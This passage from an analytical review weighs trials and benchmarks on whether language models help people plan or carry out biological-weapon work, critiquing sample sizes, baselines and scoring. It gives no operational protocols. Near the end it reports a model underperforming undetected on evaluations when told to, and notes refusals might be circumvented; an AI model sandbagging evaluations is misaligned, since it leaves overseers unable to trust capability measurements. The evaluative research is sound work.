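The exercise had no internet-only group, so it can't show whether the students worked faster with chatbots than they would have with the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues call this missing baseline "critical". Even as a demonstration of what chatbots can do, the exercise supports only part of the conclusion that Soice and colleagues drew from it, because the students gathered information and made plans, while access to an agent also requires someone to make or obtain it.

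The interim edition used the same exercise more carefully, as one of four sources for the statement that advanced models can provide scientific knowledge and guidance that people could exploit. That statement is about what models can produce, so it needs no comparison group. If reference 391 is this exercise, the report cited it eight months later as evidence that chatbots help more than the internet does.

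The claim about speed may still be true. Bengio and colleagues repeated it almost unchanged in 2026, but cited Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, a much newer model. The claim does not strictly conflict with the null results, because people can finish a plan sooner without producing a better one. Saving a few hours of reading would make little difference to an attacker who then faces months of laboratory work, though it might keep a less patient one from giving up.

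### Whether null results expire

The third objection from 2026, that the early trials are outdated, is the most important of the three. It was already foreseeable when the studies were published. Peppin and colleagues report that Soice and colleagues and the RAND researchers both presented their findings as exploratory and did not rule out that more capable LLMs would give more help.

A null result for GPT-4 does not show that a later model gives no uplift, because a trial measures the system its participants used. It does not follow that a later model would give uplift, and that claim needs its own evidence.

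How far a null result is likely to become outdated depends on why it was null. The early trials cannot distinguish between several possible reasons.

The model may have offered nothing that a search engine did not. If so, a better model could well change the result, and the improvement in test scores since 2024 makes this more likely. Or the participants may have been bad at using the model. RAND's participants varied in their experience with LLMs, and people who have used chatbots daily for three years may get more out of the same model.

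Another possibility is that information was never the main obstacle. This is a weak explanation for the trial results, because writing a plan mostly involves finding and organising information, but it is a much stronger argument about real attacks. If lack of laboratory skill or materials is what prevents attacks, a model that writes excellent plans could produce a positive result in a repeat of the RAND trial without changing the danger much.

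The last possibility is that GPT-4 did help but the trials were too small to show it. In that case, the null result would have been misleading from the start, rather than becoming outdated.

Bengio and colleagues could cite a newer trial in which AI gave substantial help, but it used a different model and different tasks, which concerned acquiring a weapon. Either difference could explain the change from a null to a positive result. The cleanest test of whether the null result still holds would give the old tasks to new participants with a current model, score their plans in the old way and include a new internet-only group.

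A new trial needs a fresh internet-only group because the baseline also changes over time. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so "the internet alone" no longer means what it did in early 2024. A new trial could find little uplift from a chatbot partly because the people without one are also getting help from AI. Such a result would not show that AI in general provides little uplift.

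Relying too heavily on the argument that null results expire as models improve could bias the literature. Trials with human participants take months to organise, run and write up, and by then a stronger model is usually available. If that alone is enough to set aside a null result, no null result can ever count as evidence against the risk, while positive results continue to count because nobody expects newer models to be less capable. Over several years, the literature would appear to show a growing danger whether or not the danger was growing.

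One way to avoid this is to keep treating a null result as valid for the models it covers. A trial that found little uplift from GPT-4 is still evidence about GPT-4 and models of similar ability, including open-weight models that people can keep using indefinitely. It also gives later researchers a starting point. Growing uplift across successive trials with the same tasks would be far better evidence of rising risk than a single positive trial alongside older null ones.

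### The critics' case

In December 2024, a few weeks before the first full edition came out, Peppin and colleagues published a review that is the most systematic statement of the sceptical view from that period. They asked whether the theories of how AI might increase biological risk were sound and whether researchers had good methods for testing them, and they found the research immature on both counts. They concluded that popular concerns about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence".

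Three of the paper's thirteen authors, Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, are also listed as authors on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Four others worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop language models and have a commercial interest in how governments see the risk. Because those four are less than half of the authors, the paper would not get an asterisk under the report's rule.

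The critics note that the one exercise that claimed a striking result had no comparison group, and that when researchers added an internet baseline, they found no statistically significant uplift. They also argue that finding information is an early step towards an attack, and that someone still has to make an agent and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at any later step. OpenAI acknowledged in discussing its own trial that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

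They also quote a US government advisory body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. That conclusion does not follow, because LLMs can also provide uplift by selecting and explaining public information. Students learn faster with a good textbook, even though everything in it is already in the research literature.

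The critics argue that the remaining barriers are high, citing estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. This suggests that most people with a chatbot would fail. But the figure also gives reason for concern, because if so few people are capable, anything that passes on even part of their expertise could greatly increase their number. One source for the figure is Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the 2023 student exercise, who was warning about the danger of publicly identifying a pandemic virus.

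Given the argument about later steps, they recommend that researchers study the whole path from idea to release and design trials with clear controls and realistic conditions. They also suggest concentrating on models built or adapted for biology, partly because researchers were still struggling to get general models to outperform specialised ones. By 2026, general models did so well on tests of biological expertise that this suggestion has held up badly where knowledge is concerned. The call for trials that go beyond planning has held up much better.

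Peppin and colleagues describe the research as nascent, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. If so, these weaknesses undermine null results as much as positive ones. In one place they write that the literature "does not support" the idea that current LLMs significantly increase the risk, which is a fair summary of the trials they reviewed. In another they make the stronger claim that the evidence suggests LLMs do not meaningfully increase it. Trials of this size could support that claim only if "meaningfully" meant a very large effect.

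Even a small trial that finds no significant uplift is some evidence, mainly against large effects. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to give no uplift or an uplift of 0.8 standard deviations should lower the chance of uplift to about 18% after one null result from a trial with 25 people per group. If the alternative is 0.5 standard deviations, the chance falls only to 38%, and if it is 0.2, to 48%. People who feared in 2023 that chatbots had already transformed the ability to plan an attack therefore had good reason to worry less after the trials, but those who suspected a modest effect had little reason to change their minds.

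Much of the remaining disagreement is over the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues place it on those who believe in the danger, opening their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It is debatable whether the claim is extraordinary. It is not strange to think that a system trained on a large part of the scientific literature might help people with science, and companies advertise their models on that basis. The claim that such help would lead to a successful attack is much bolder, so the demand for strong evidence is easier to defend there. Peppin and colleagues also write that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible, that biological harm from AI is a future risk rather than an immediate threat, and that each new generation of models needs fresh assessment.

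To provide reassurance, researchers would have to decide in advance what size of effect matters and recruit enough participants to rule out anything larger. For an 80% chance of excluding an uplift of 0.2 standard deviations when the true uplift is zero, they would need about 310 people in each group, for a total six times OpenAI's. Even then, under the marking scheme used above, an effect just below that limit could raise the share of workable plans from 2.3% to about 3.6%.

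## The trials of 2025 and 2026

Bengio and colleagues contrast the early null results with a newer trial by Anthropic, which tested its own model. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial in about a page. People who had Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. A far larger trial, reported in February 2026, had novices do laboratory tasks with or without models of the same generation. Those with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without. The 2026 edition relies on the first result and was published two weeks before the second.

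### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic recruited the participants, all contractors, through SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

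| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

All participants, including those with Opus 4, made errors that the graders considered critical. A score of 63% therefore means that the plans earned more of the available marks, not that they had a 63% chance of success.

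Anthropic did not explain what the "±" figures measure, and the strength of the evidence depends on the answer. If they are standard deviations, and each group had nine people, the 38-point advantage for Opus 4 has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. If they are 95% margins of error on each group's average, the margin for the advantage is about 18 points. The advantage is clearly above zero in both cases. If they are standard errors, the margin is about 39 points and the advantage just misses statistical significance. The 17-point advantage for Sonnet 4 is clearly above zero only if the figures are standard deviations.

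Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 fell below the lower limit, but close enough to it that the company would not rule out danger, which contributed to its decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. The upper limit was impossible to reach because the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores for everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's scores. If the group's nine or so members had averaged 35%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of 1.8.

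### A "real-world" study on paper

Bengio and colleagues called this a "real-world uplift study" in which AI without safeguards gave "substantial assistance in bioweapon acquisition proxy tasks". The participants wrote documents, though this description could easily suggest that they ordered materials or worked at a bench. In a separate article, Anthropic describes its trials as tests of AI's ability to help plan a hypothetical acquisition.

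Anthropic's trial was not "real-world" in the ordinary sense. Anthropic itself wrote that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", which also involve hands-on know-how, access to materials and persistence. The label does fit the way Bengio and colleagues use it elsewhere in the edition, for uplift studies in general as opposed to tests of a model by itself.

"Proxy task" is also a slightly odd description, since the trial was about the weapon itself and left out only the practical work. "A controlled trial of written plans" would have been more informative.

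### Why one small trial carried so much weight

Two of the edition's objections to the earlier trials, small samples and potentially unrepresentative participants, also apply to Anthropic's trial. Its groups were less than half the size of those in OpenAI's 2024 trial, and contractors paid to write a plan over two days are not obviously more like attackers than students are. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) call samples of 8 to 10 people "extremely small" in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

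There were still fair reasons to take the result seriously. A 38-point gain is large, and the model was far newer than GPT-4. Anthropic had also tested three models on the same kind of task and measured uplift of 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, the most capable of them. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the Sonnet 3.7 figure comes from an earlier round that Deloitte rescored, and the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the final model.

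The writers also had few other trials to choose from. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a July 2025 index of AI companies, lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run such a trial. The index must cover only recent models, since OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before.

None of this makes up for the lack of replication. Anthropic designed the trial and tested its own product. Its short published account doesn't mention random assignment or whether the graders knew which plans came from which group. The edition adds a caveat that larger studies are needed to its broader sentence about help with weapons development, but not to the sentence about "substantial assistance". Someone who saw only that second sentence quoted would not learn how few people took part.

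### Eight weeks at the bench

The larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came out on 18 February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Most of the team works at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

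Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory between June and August 2025. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the "core sequence", which models the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used only harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so participants never carried out the whole process.

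The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These models included Claude Opus 4, which had done so well in Anthropic's planning trial. The internet group could not use AI, and the team blocked even AI-written summaries in search results.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
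| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Only nine people across both groups completed the task. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, but a 95% interval suited to such small counts runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

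The trial rules out the 15-point gain that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted, from 12% without AI to 27% with it, because that gain is well outside the interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But the work proved so hard for both groups that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

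### Signs of a smaller effect

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success at this task was statistically significant. But Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Two-sided tests, which also allow for harm, would roughly double the p-values and leave the result for regular attenders on the border of significance.

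The team divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. (Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives 16 out of 17.) This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through all the later steps. It still suggests that AI helped people get started, and people who were further along after eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually.

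The team fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model treats the tasks as related, so that data from tasks with many successes help to estimate AI's effect on tasks with few, and it accounts for differences in participants' ability. It estimates that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

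This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also assumes that AI helps to a broadly similar degree across tasks. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because it also uses results from tasks where the AI group did better. That is reasonable if the tasks have much in common, but less so if AI is good at explaining how to grow cells and poor at helping to assemble DNA, as the participants' chat logs suggest.

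The model's figure of 1.4 also applies to a single task. The three core tasks were neither independent nor equally hard, so the figure can't simply be cubed to conclude that AI nearly triples the chance of completing the sequence.

### The study the edition was waiting for

Bengio and colleagues mentioned that the Frontier Model Forum had jointly funded a further study of novices and had not yet reported the results. This is almost certainly the Hong trial, since Hong and colleagues thank the Forum, the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation for grants. A passage from Anthropic, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, also describes a larger laboratory study funded through the Forum together with Sentinel Bio. The 2026 edition still lists the results as unreported.

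The trial's industry funding matters because the main result is convenient for AI companies. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and the funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. However, the team registered its main outcome before the work began, and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI. The team also published its analysis code, and outsiders can check far more of this trial than of Anthropic's.

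One of its senior authors discusses the practical side in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether results from the quicker tests that companies use still indicate what they appear to. He sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

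### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Their novices attempted difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat human experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

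The trial was less well controlled than Hong's. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, did the coding tasks, usually one each. A few participants found full benchmark questions online, and the researchers could not rule out that participants used AI outside the trial's platform. The comparison with experts is also uneven, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

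The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. The novices sometimes made the answers worse by overruling a correct suggestion or failing to ask for what they needed. This suggests that trials with novices can understate what a more practised user would get from a model. It also shows how different these tasks are from laboratory work, where a novice can't just copy down a model's answer and has to carry out the physical steps.

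Trials of newer models have also tested written work rather than laboratory work, and some have used specialists instead of novices. In a trial reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a significant difference. No plan was fully viable. The result doesn't settle the edition's open question about whether AI helps experts or novices more, because nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with specialists.

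### Better plans, but no more finished work

The planning and laboratory trials conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, AI helped people earn partial credit. Participants with AI got higher marks from Deloitte in Anthropic's planning trial and completed more steps in Hong's laboratory trial. Neither trial showed a benefit on its stricter measure, since nobody in Anthropic's trial avoided critical errors and Hong's AI group completed the core sequence no more often than the control group. Comparing Anthropic's partial scores with Hong's completion rates therefore mixes two different measures as well as two kinds of work.

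The partial gains still differ in size. Both trials used Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the difference. The time limits probably explain some of it. Quick access to organised information is a large advantage when people have two days to write a plan, but over eight weeks with unlimited attempts, people without AI can watch videos, make mistakes and catch up. A planning trial that gave everyone a month might find a smaller difference, though nobody has run one.

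Laboratory work also reveals errors that are easy to miss in a written plan. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as participants without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a demonstration than from a description. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

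Poor use of the models may also be part of the explanation. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at growing cells. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that people used the models too little, though those who used AI more did not necessarily use it well.

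These results support the 2026 edition's phrase "substantial assistance" as a description of planning, but not its broader sentence about "weapons development", which a reader would take to include laboratory work. They are more consistent with the edition's other verdict, that evidence of uplift is "mixed". But the results now seem to vary more with the kind of work than with the age of the model, since the same generation of models helped a great deal with planning and little, if at all, with completing laboratory work.

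The Hong trial also does not show that AI is harmless in a laboratory. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so the trial did not test whether AI helps with those steps. About half of the participants were studying biology or a related science, and 81% were undergraduates. (*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes all 153 as undergraduates.) A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than the participants did, or use software built on top of the models. The result applies only to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

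The result should still lower some estimates of the risk. The senior author writes in the post for METR that it surprised most specialists and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once people had seen the result and one another's predictions. The forecasters also considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

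## Test scores and comparisons with experts

A trial with human participants takes months, but a company can give a new model a written test before every release. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their latest models. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

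Scores on these tests rose quickly after 2024, and the best models now beat specialists on several of them. What this means for weapons depends on the questions, the specialists used for comparison and how the evaluators calculated the scores.

### How the tests work

A benchmark comes with an answer key, so evaluators can compare models with one another and with people who answer the same questions. ProtocolQA, part of a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench, is typical. Its makers introduced errors into published laboratory protocols by changing or leaving out a step. The model reads about an experiment that went wrong and picks the correction from a list. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model built for programming, the test has 82 questions. With so few, a score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points.

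Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in laboratories. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They criticize another common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, even more strongly, comparing its questions to a science quiz.

The answer format affects scores too. Guessing on a question with four options and one right answer succeeds 25% of the time. It succeeds much less often on a "multiple-response" question, where the test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Other tests require a written answer, which a person or another AI system marks against a list of criteria.

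In an expert-preference test, raters see two texts on the same task, one from a model and one from a specialist, and choose the better one. If the texts are equally good, the model should win about 50% of the time. Because raters compare the texts with each other and not with an answer key, one text can win even if both plans are unworkable.

### From "some ability" to the o1 results

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI Interim Report* stated that advanced models had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments", and that web search and specialised software could improve this ability.

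By January 2025 he had numbers, nearly all of them from OpenAI's tests of o1.

| Test | Earlier model | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons plans: how often raters preferred the model's to a PhD-level expert's | Not given | 72% |
| Laboratory instructions: how often raters preferred the model's to a PhD-level expert's | 55% (GPT-4) | 80% |
| Errors in laboratory plans: accuracy in finding them | 57% | 73% |
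| Questions about releasing a biological weapon: share answered correctly | 15% (GPT-4o) | 80% |

The preference rates are easier to interpret as differences in quality. If the quality of the models' and the experts' texts varies along bell curves with the same spread, a preference rate *P* corresponds to an average difference of

√2 × Φ⁻¹(*P*)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. On this assumption, GPT-4's 55% is a lead of only 0.18 standard deviations over the experts. The lead for o1 is 0.82 on weapons plans and 1.19 on laboratory instructions. Raters therefore found GPT-4's instructions barely better than the experts' and o1's clearly better. Bengio did not report how many comparisons the raters made. With 50 comparisons, the 72% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and with 500, about 4.

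The jump from GPT-4o's 15% to o1's 80% on release questions is striking but hard to interpret. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in September, so the apparent improvement took four months. But 15% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Either the questions had a harder format, or GPT-4o refused to answer some of them and the evaluators counted its refusals as mistakes. If refusals explain much of the low score, part of the jump came from o1 refusing less often. Bengio also reported that the older GPT-4 had answered 60–75% of weapons-related questions correctly on a different test, so scores from separate tests are weak evidence of a trend.

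The January 2025 edition describes o1's 80% score in two ways. Bengio labelled it in a chart as the share of questions answered correctly, but in the text he called it success in "simulated" delivery tasks, alongside 100% for mass production. A reader could take the second description to mean that o1 had worked through a realistic simulation. Bengio cautioned that test details were not available, so it was unclear how well the tests reflected practical difficulties.

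Bengio noted that there had been no test with novices and that the laboratory instructions left out crucial safety details, such as when to wear protective equipment. An experienced scientist would probably notice the omission, but a beginner could get hurt. This makes the instructions less useful to a novice attacker, but it also means AI could cause accidents among people with no bad intentions.

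### Better than 94% of virologists

The best-known result in the later texts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with an average of almost six years' research experience, wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

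The final test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions with images partly test the interim edition's expectation that models able to interpret images would be better at troubleshooting. However, answering a question about a photograph that has already been chosen is easier than helping someone who does not know what to photograph.

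SecureBio gave each virologist a set of questions matched to the areas in which they said they were most competent, and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and when SecureBio compared it with each virologist on that person's own questions, it beat 94% of them.

The 94% therefore means that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists tested. It answered about 44% of the questions correctly, getting about 181 of 322 wrong. The comparison group was also fairly small. SecureBio placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above 81% of the virologists and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet above 75%. All three percentages would fit a group of 36 people, for example, in which case o3 would have outscored 34 of them.

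The virologists averaged 22.1% on this test, but they run successful experiments in their jobs. In a laboratory they can repeat an experiment, look at the sample again or ask a colleague. The test included none of this, so their low average does not mean that they are bad at their work.

The format also lowers everyone's score. Ho and Berg report that the virologists took the multiple-response version, in which one wrong selection makes the whole answer wrong. If each question had five statements and a test-taker had the same chance of judging each one correctly, the virologists' score of 22.1% would require judging 74% of the statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would require 85%. The model is still clearly ahead, but the gap looks much smaller than it does in the original scores, where o3's is about twice the virologists'.

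SecureBio based each answer in the key on agreement among a few virologists, and was surprised by how often other virologists disagreed with these answers. The team thinks that models do well because they have absorbed the combined views of many specialists. That would be useful to someone without colleagues to ask. But a model also earns a point for giving the agreed answer when that answer is wrong.

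In the First Key Update, from October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "current language models" troubleshoot better than 94% of the experts tested, although only o3 had done so. They named o3 in the 2026 edition, but both publications give the 94% without either accuracy figure.

SecureBio's results also show that when Bengio credited models with "some ability" in the interim edition, he understated how well at least one existing model could answer such questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, had come out three months earlier, in February 2024. Bengio could not have known how it scored, because SecureBio published its results later.

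### How a low baseline raises the score

The January 2025 chart plots the percentage of questions or structures that each model got right, and compares new results with the previous best. Bengio warned that researchers had few standard benchmarks and calculated accuracy in different ways. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead plotted results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with each score as a percentage of the experts' score.

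The 2026 scale makes it easy to see when models overtook specialists, but it exaggerates gains on tests where the specialists scored poorly. On the virology test, o3's 43.8% is 198% of the experts' 22.1%. The table shows how the same 21.7-point lead would look on two imaginary tests where experts scored higher.

| Experts' score | Model's score | Model as a percentage of experts | Highest possible value |
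|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1% (virology test) | 43.8% | 198% | 452% |
| 50% (imaginary) | 71.7% | 143% | 200% |
| 75% (imaginary) | 96.7% | 129% | 133% |

On this scale, o3 has the highest value, even though it gets most questions wrong and the model in the last row makes hardly any mistakes. To judge how reliable a model's advice is, readers also need its original accuracy.

Each line in the chart also shows the best score any model had achieved by that date, so it stays flat when a newer model does worse or refuses to answer. This is a sensible way to show what the best available system can do, but readers can learn little from it about a typical one.

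A model may not need any special strength in biology to reach the expert score on a hard test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the programming model's results on the virology test and a related test on dangerous human pathogens. The model roughly matched the human experts on both, though it did no better than other open models. Its performance may partly reflect broad scientific knowledge, but the experts' low average also makes their score easier to match.

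### From a test score to a real danger

A high score shows that a model can answer certain questions under certain conditions. Several other things must be true before that ability makes an attack more likely.

Evaluators first have to find out what the model can do, which they call elicitation. If the model refuses to answer or lacks the tools that a real user would have, the score will be too low. If evaluators try many prompts and report the best result, the score may be higher than most users would get. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviewed companies' technical reports and found that none described these conditions well.

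The questions must also be relevant to what an attacker needs. The same review found that companies gave too few examples of their test questions for outsiders to judge relevance easily. Ho and Berg consider the virology test far more informative than ProtocolQA or the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy because it covers practical problems in work with animal viruses. But SecureBio stresses that the virology test does not measure how hazardous a model is. It covers only standard techniques that scientists use every day, and SecureBio left out some material it considered too dangerous.

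A novice then has to be able to use the answers. Each question in the virology test includes a clear description of the experiment by a specialist who knew which details mattered. A novice may leave out an important detail or fail to notice that anything has gone wrong. SecureBio accepts that asking such questions takes some expertise, but says that manuals, tutorials and AI systems can help people reach the point where they would otherwise need a specialist. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with a model's help often scored lower than the model did alone.

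Good advice also has to lead to successful hands-on work. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI can provide some kinds of "tacit knowledge", the practical expertise that people usually gain in a laboratory, and cited the virology result as an example. That claim is reasonable for knowledge that specialists pass on in conversation, such as what a strange result probably means, but it does not extend to what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by practising. A written test cannot measure that skill because the test involves no physical work.

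Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ho and Berg think sceptics somewhat exaggerate the importance of physical skill, because virologists discussing the risks of synthetic viruses do not treat it as the main obstacle. The null result in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives the sceptics more support.

A novice who mastered the laboratory work would still face the other stages of a project. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. But many people already have access to one through their work. A model's advice could remove a larger share of the remaining difficulty for them, though they are also less likely to be novices.

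### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

The argument that test scores overstate the risk is based on how much the tests leave out. A test presents one well-described problem at a time, with an answer specialists have agreed on. An attacker would face a long series of poorly understood problems, and wrong advice at one point could ruin months of work. Ho and Berg write that benchmarks practically always fail to capture the complexity of the real world. Peppin and colleagues warned governments against relying on or requiring assessments with a weak theoretical basis, and wanted them to begin with a precise account of how AI could contribute to physical harm.

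The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the dispute that follows when a test is too easy. A model scores among the top 1% of contestants in a biology olympiad. Some people conclude that it could soon teach terrorists, while others reply that it is repeating facts anyone could have looked up. The score cannot settle the dispute because both sides expected it. A more useful test would be hard enough that a high score would surprise its critics.

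The virology test meets part of that demand because its questions are hard to answer with a web search. Scores on it are therefore a better reason for concern than an olympiad score.

The tests might also understate what AI can do. In their discussion of cyberattacks in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that a benchmark may count an attempt as a failure because of an error that a human could easily fix. The same applies to laboratory advice, since an answer with four correct judgements and one mistake earns nothing on a multiple-response question but might help a scientist who spots the mistake. Ho and Berg add that models do worse in this format than when they write answers in their own words, which is closer to how people use them.

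Models can also appear less capable than they are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model underperformed without being detected when evaluators told it to. This makes it harder for evaluators to be sure that a low score reflects a lack of ability. It is not evidence that Astra has hidden any knowledge of biology, because the model was following instructions.

A poor score is reassuring only if the model attempted the questions. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas a good score is ambiguous. But a model that refuses most questions also scores poorly, and someone who found a way around the refusals could still get the information from it.

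These arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different things. The tests may well understate how much useful advice a model could give a capable user. But readers would overestimate the danger if they took a score above the experts' as a sign that novices could do the experts' work. The planning and laboratory trials of 2025 are consistent with both points.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that studies of people doing biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, and ranks tests of models below them and above purely theoretical arguments. This ranking seems right for questions about novices. Tests also have a use that human studies do not, because companies can repeat them on each new model to find out which models are worth the cost of a study.

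Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that his team went beyond written tests and checked AI-generated protocols in a real laboratory. A protocol that works there is much better evidence than one that raters like. But it does not show whether novices could follow the protocol, since a beginner may fail with instructions that are clear to trained staff.

### Scores in 2026

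By April 2026, the best models had outscored every specialist in some of SecureBio's comparison groups. That month, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 score | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
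| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with high-concern human pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile of experts on all four tests, although the model got nearly half the virology questions wrong. The percentile is imprecise because specialists often answered only some of the questions. On World Class Biology, one expert scored higher than GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions.

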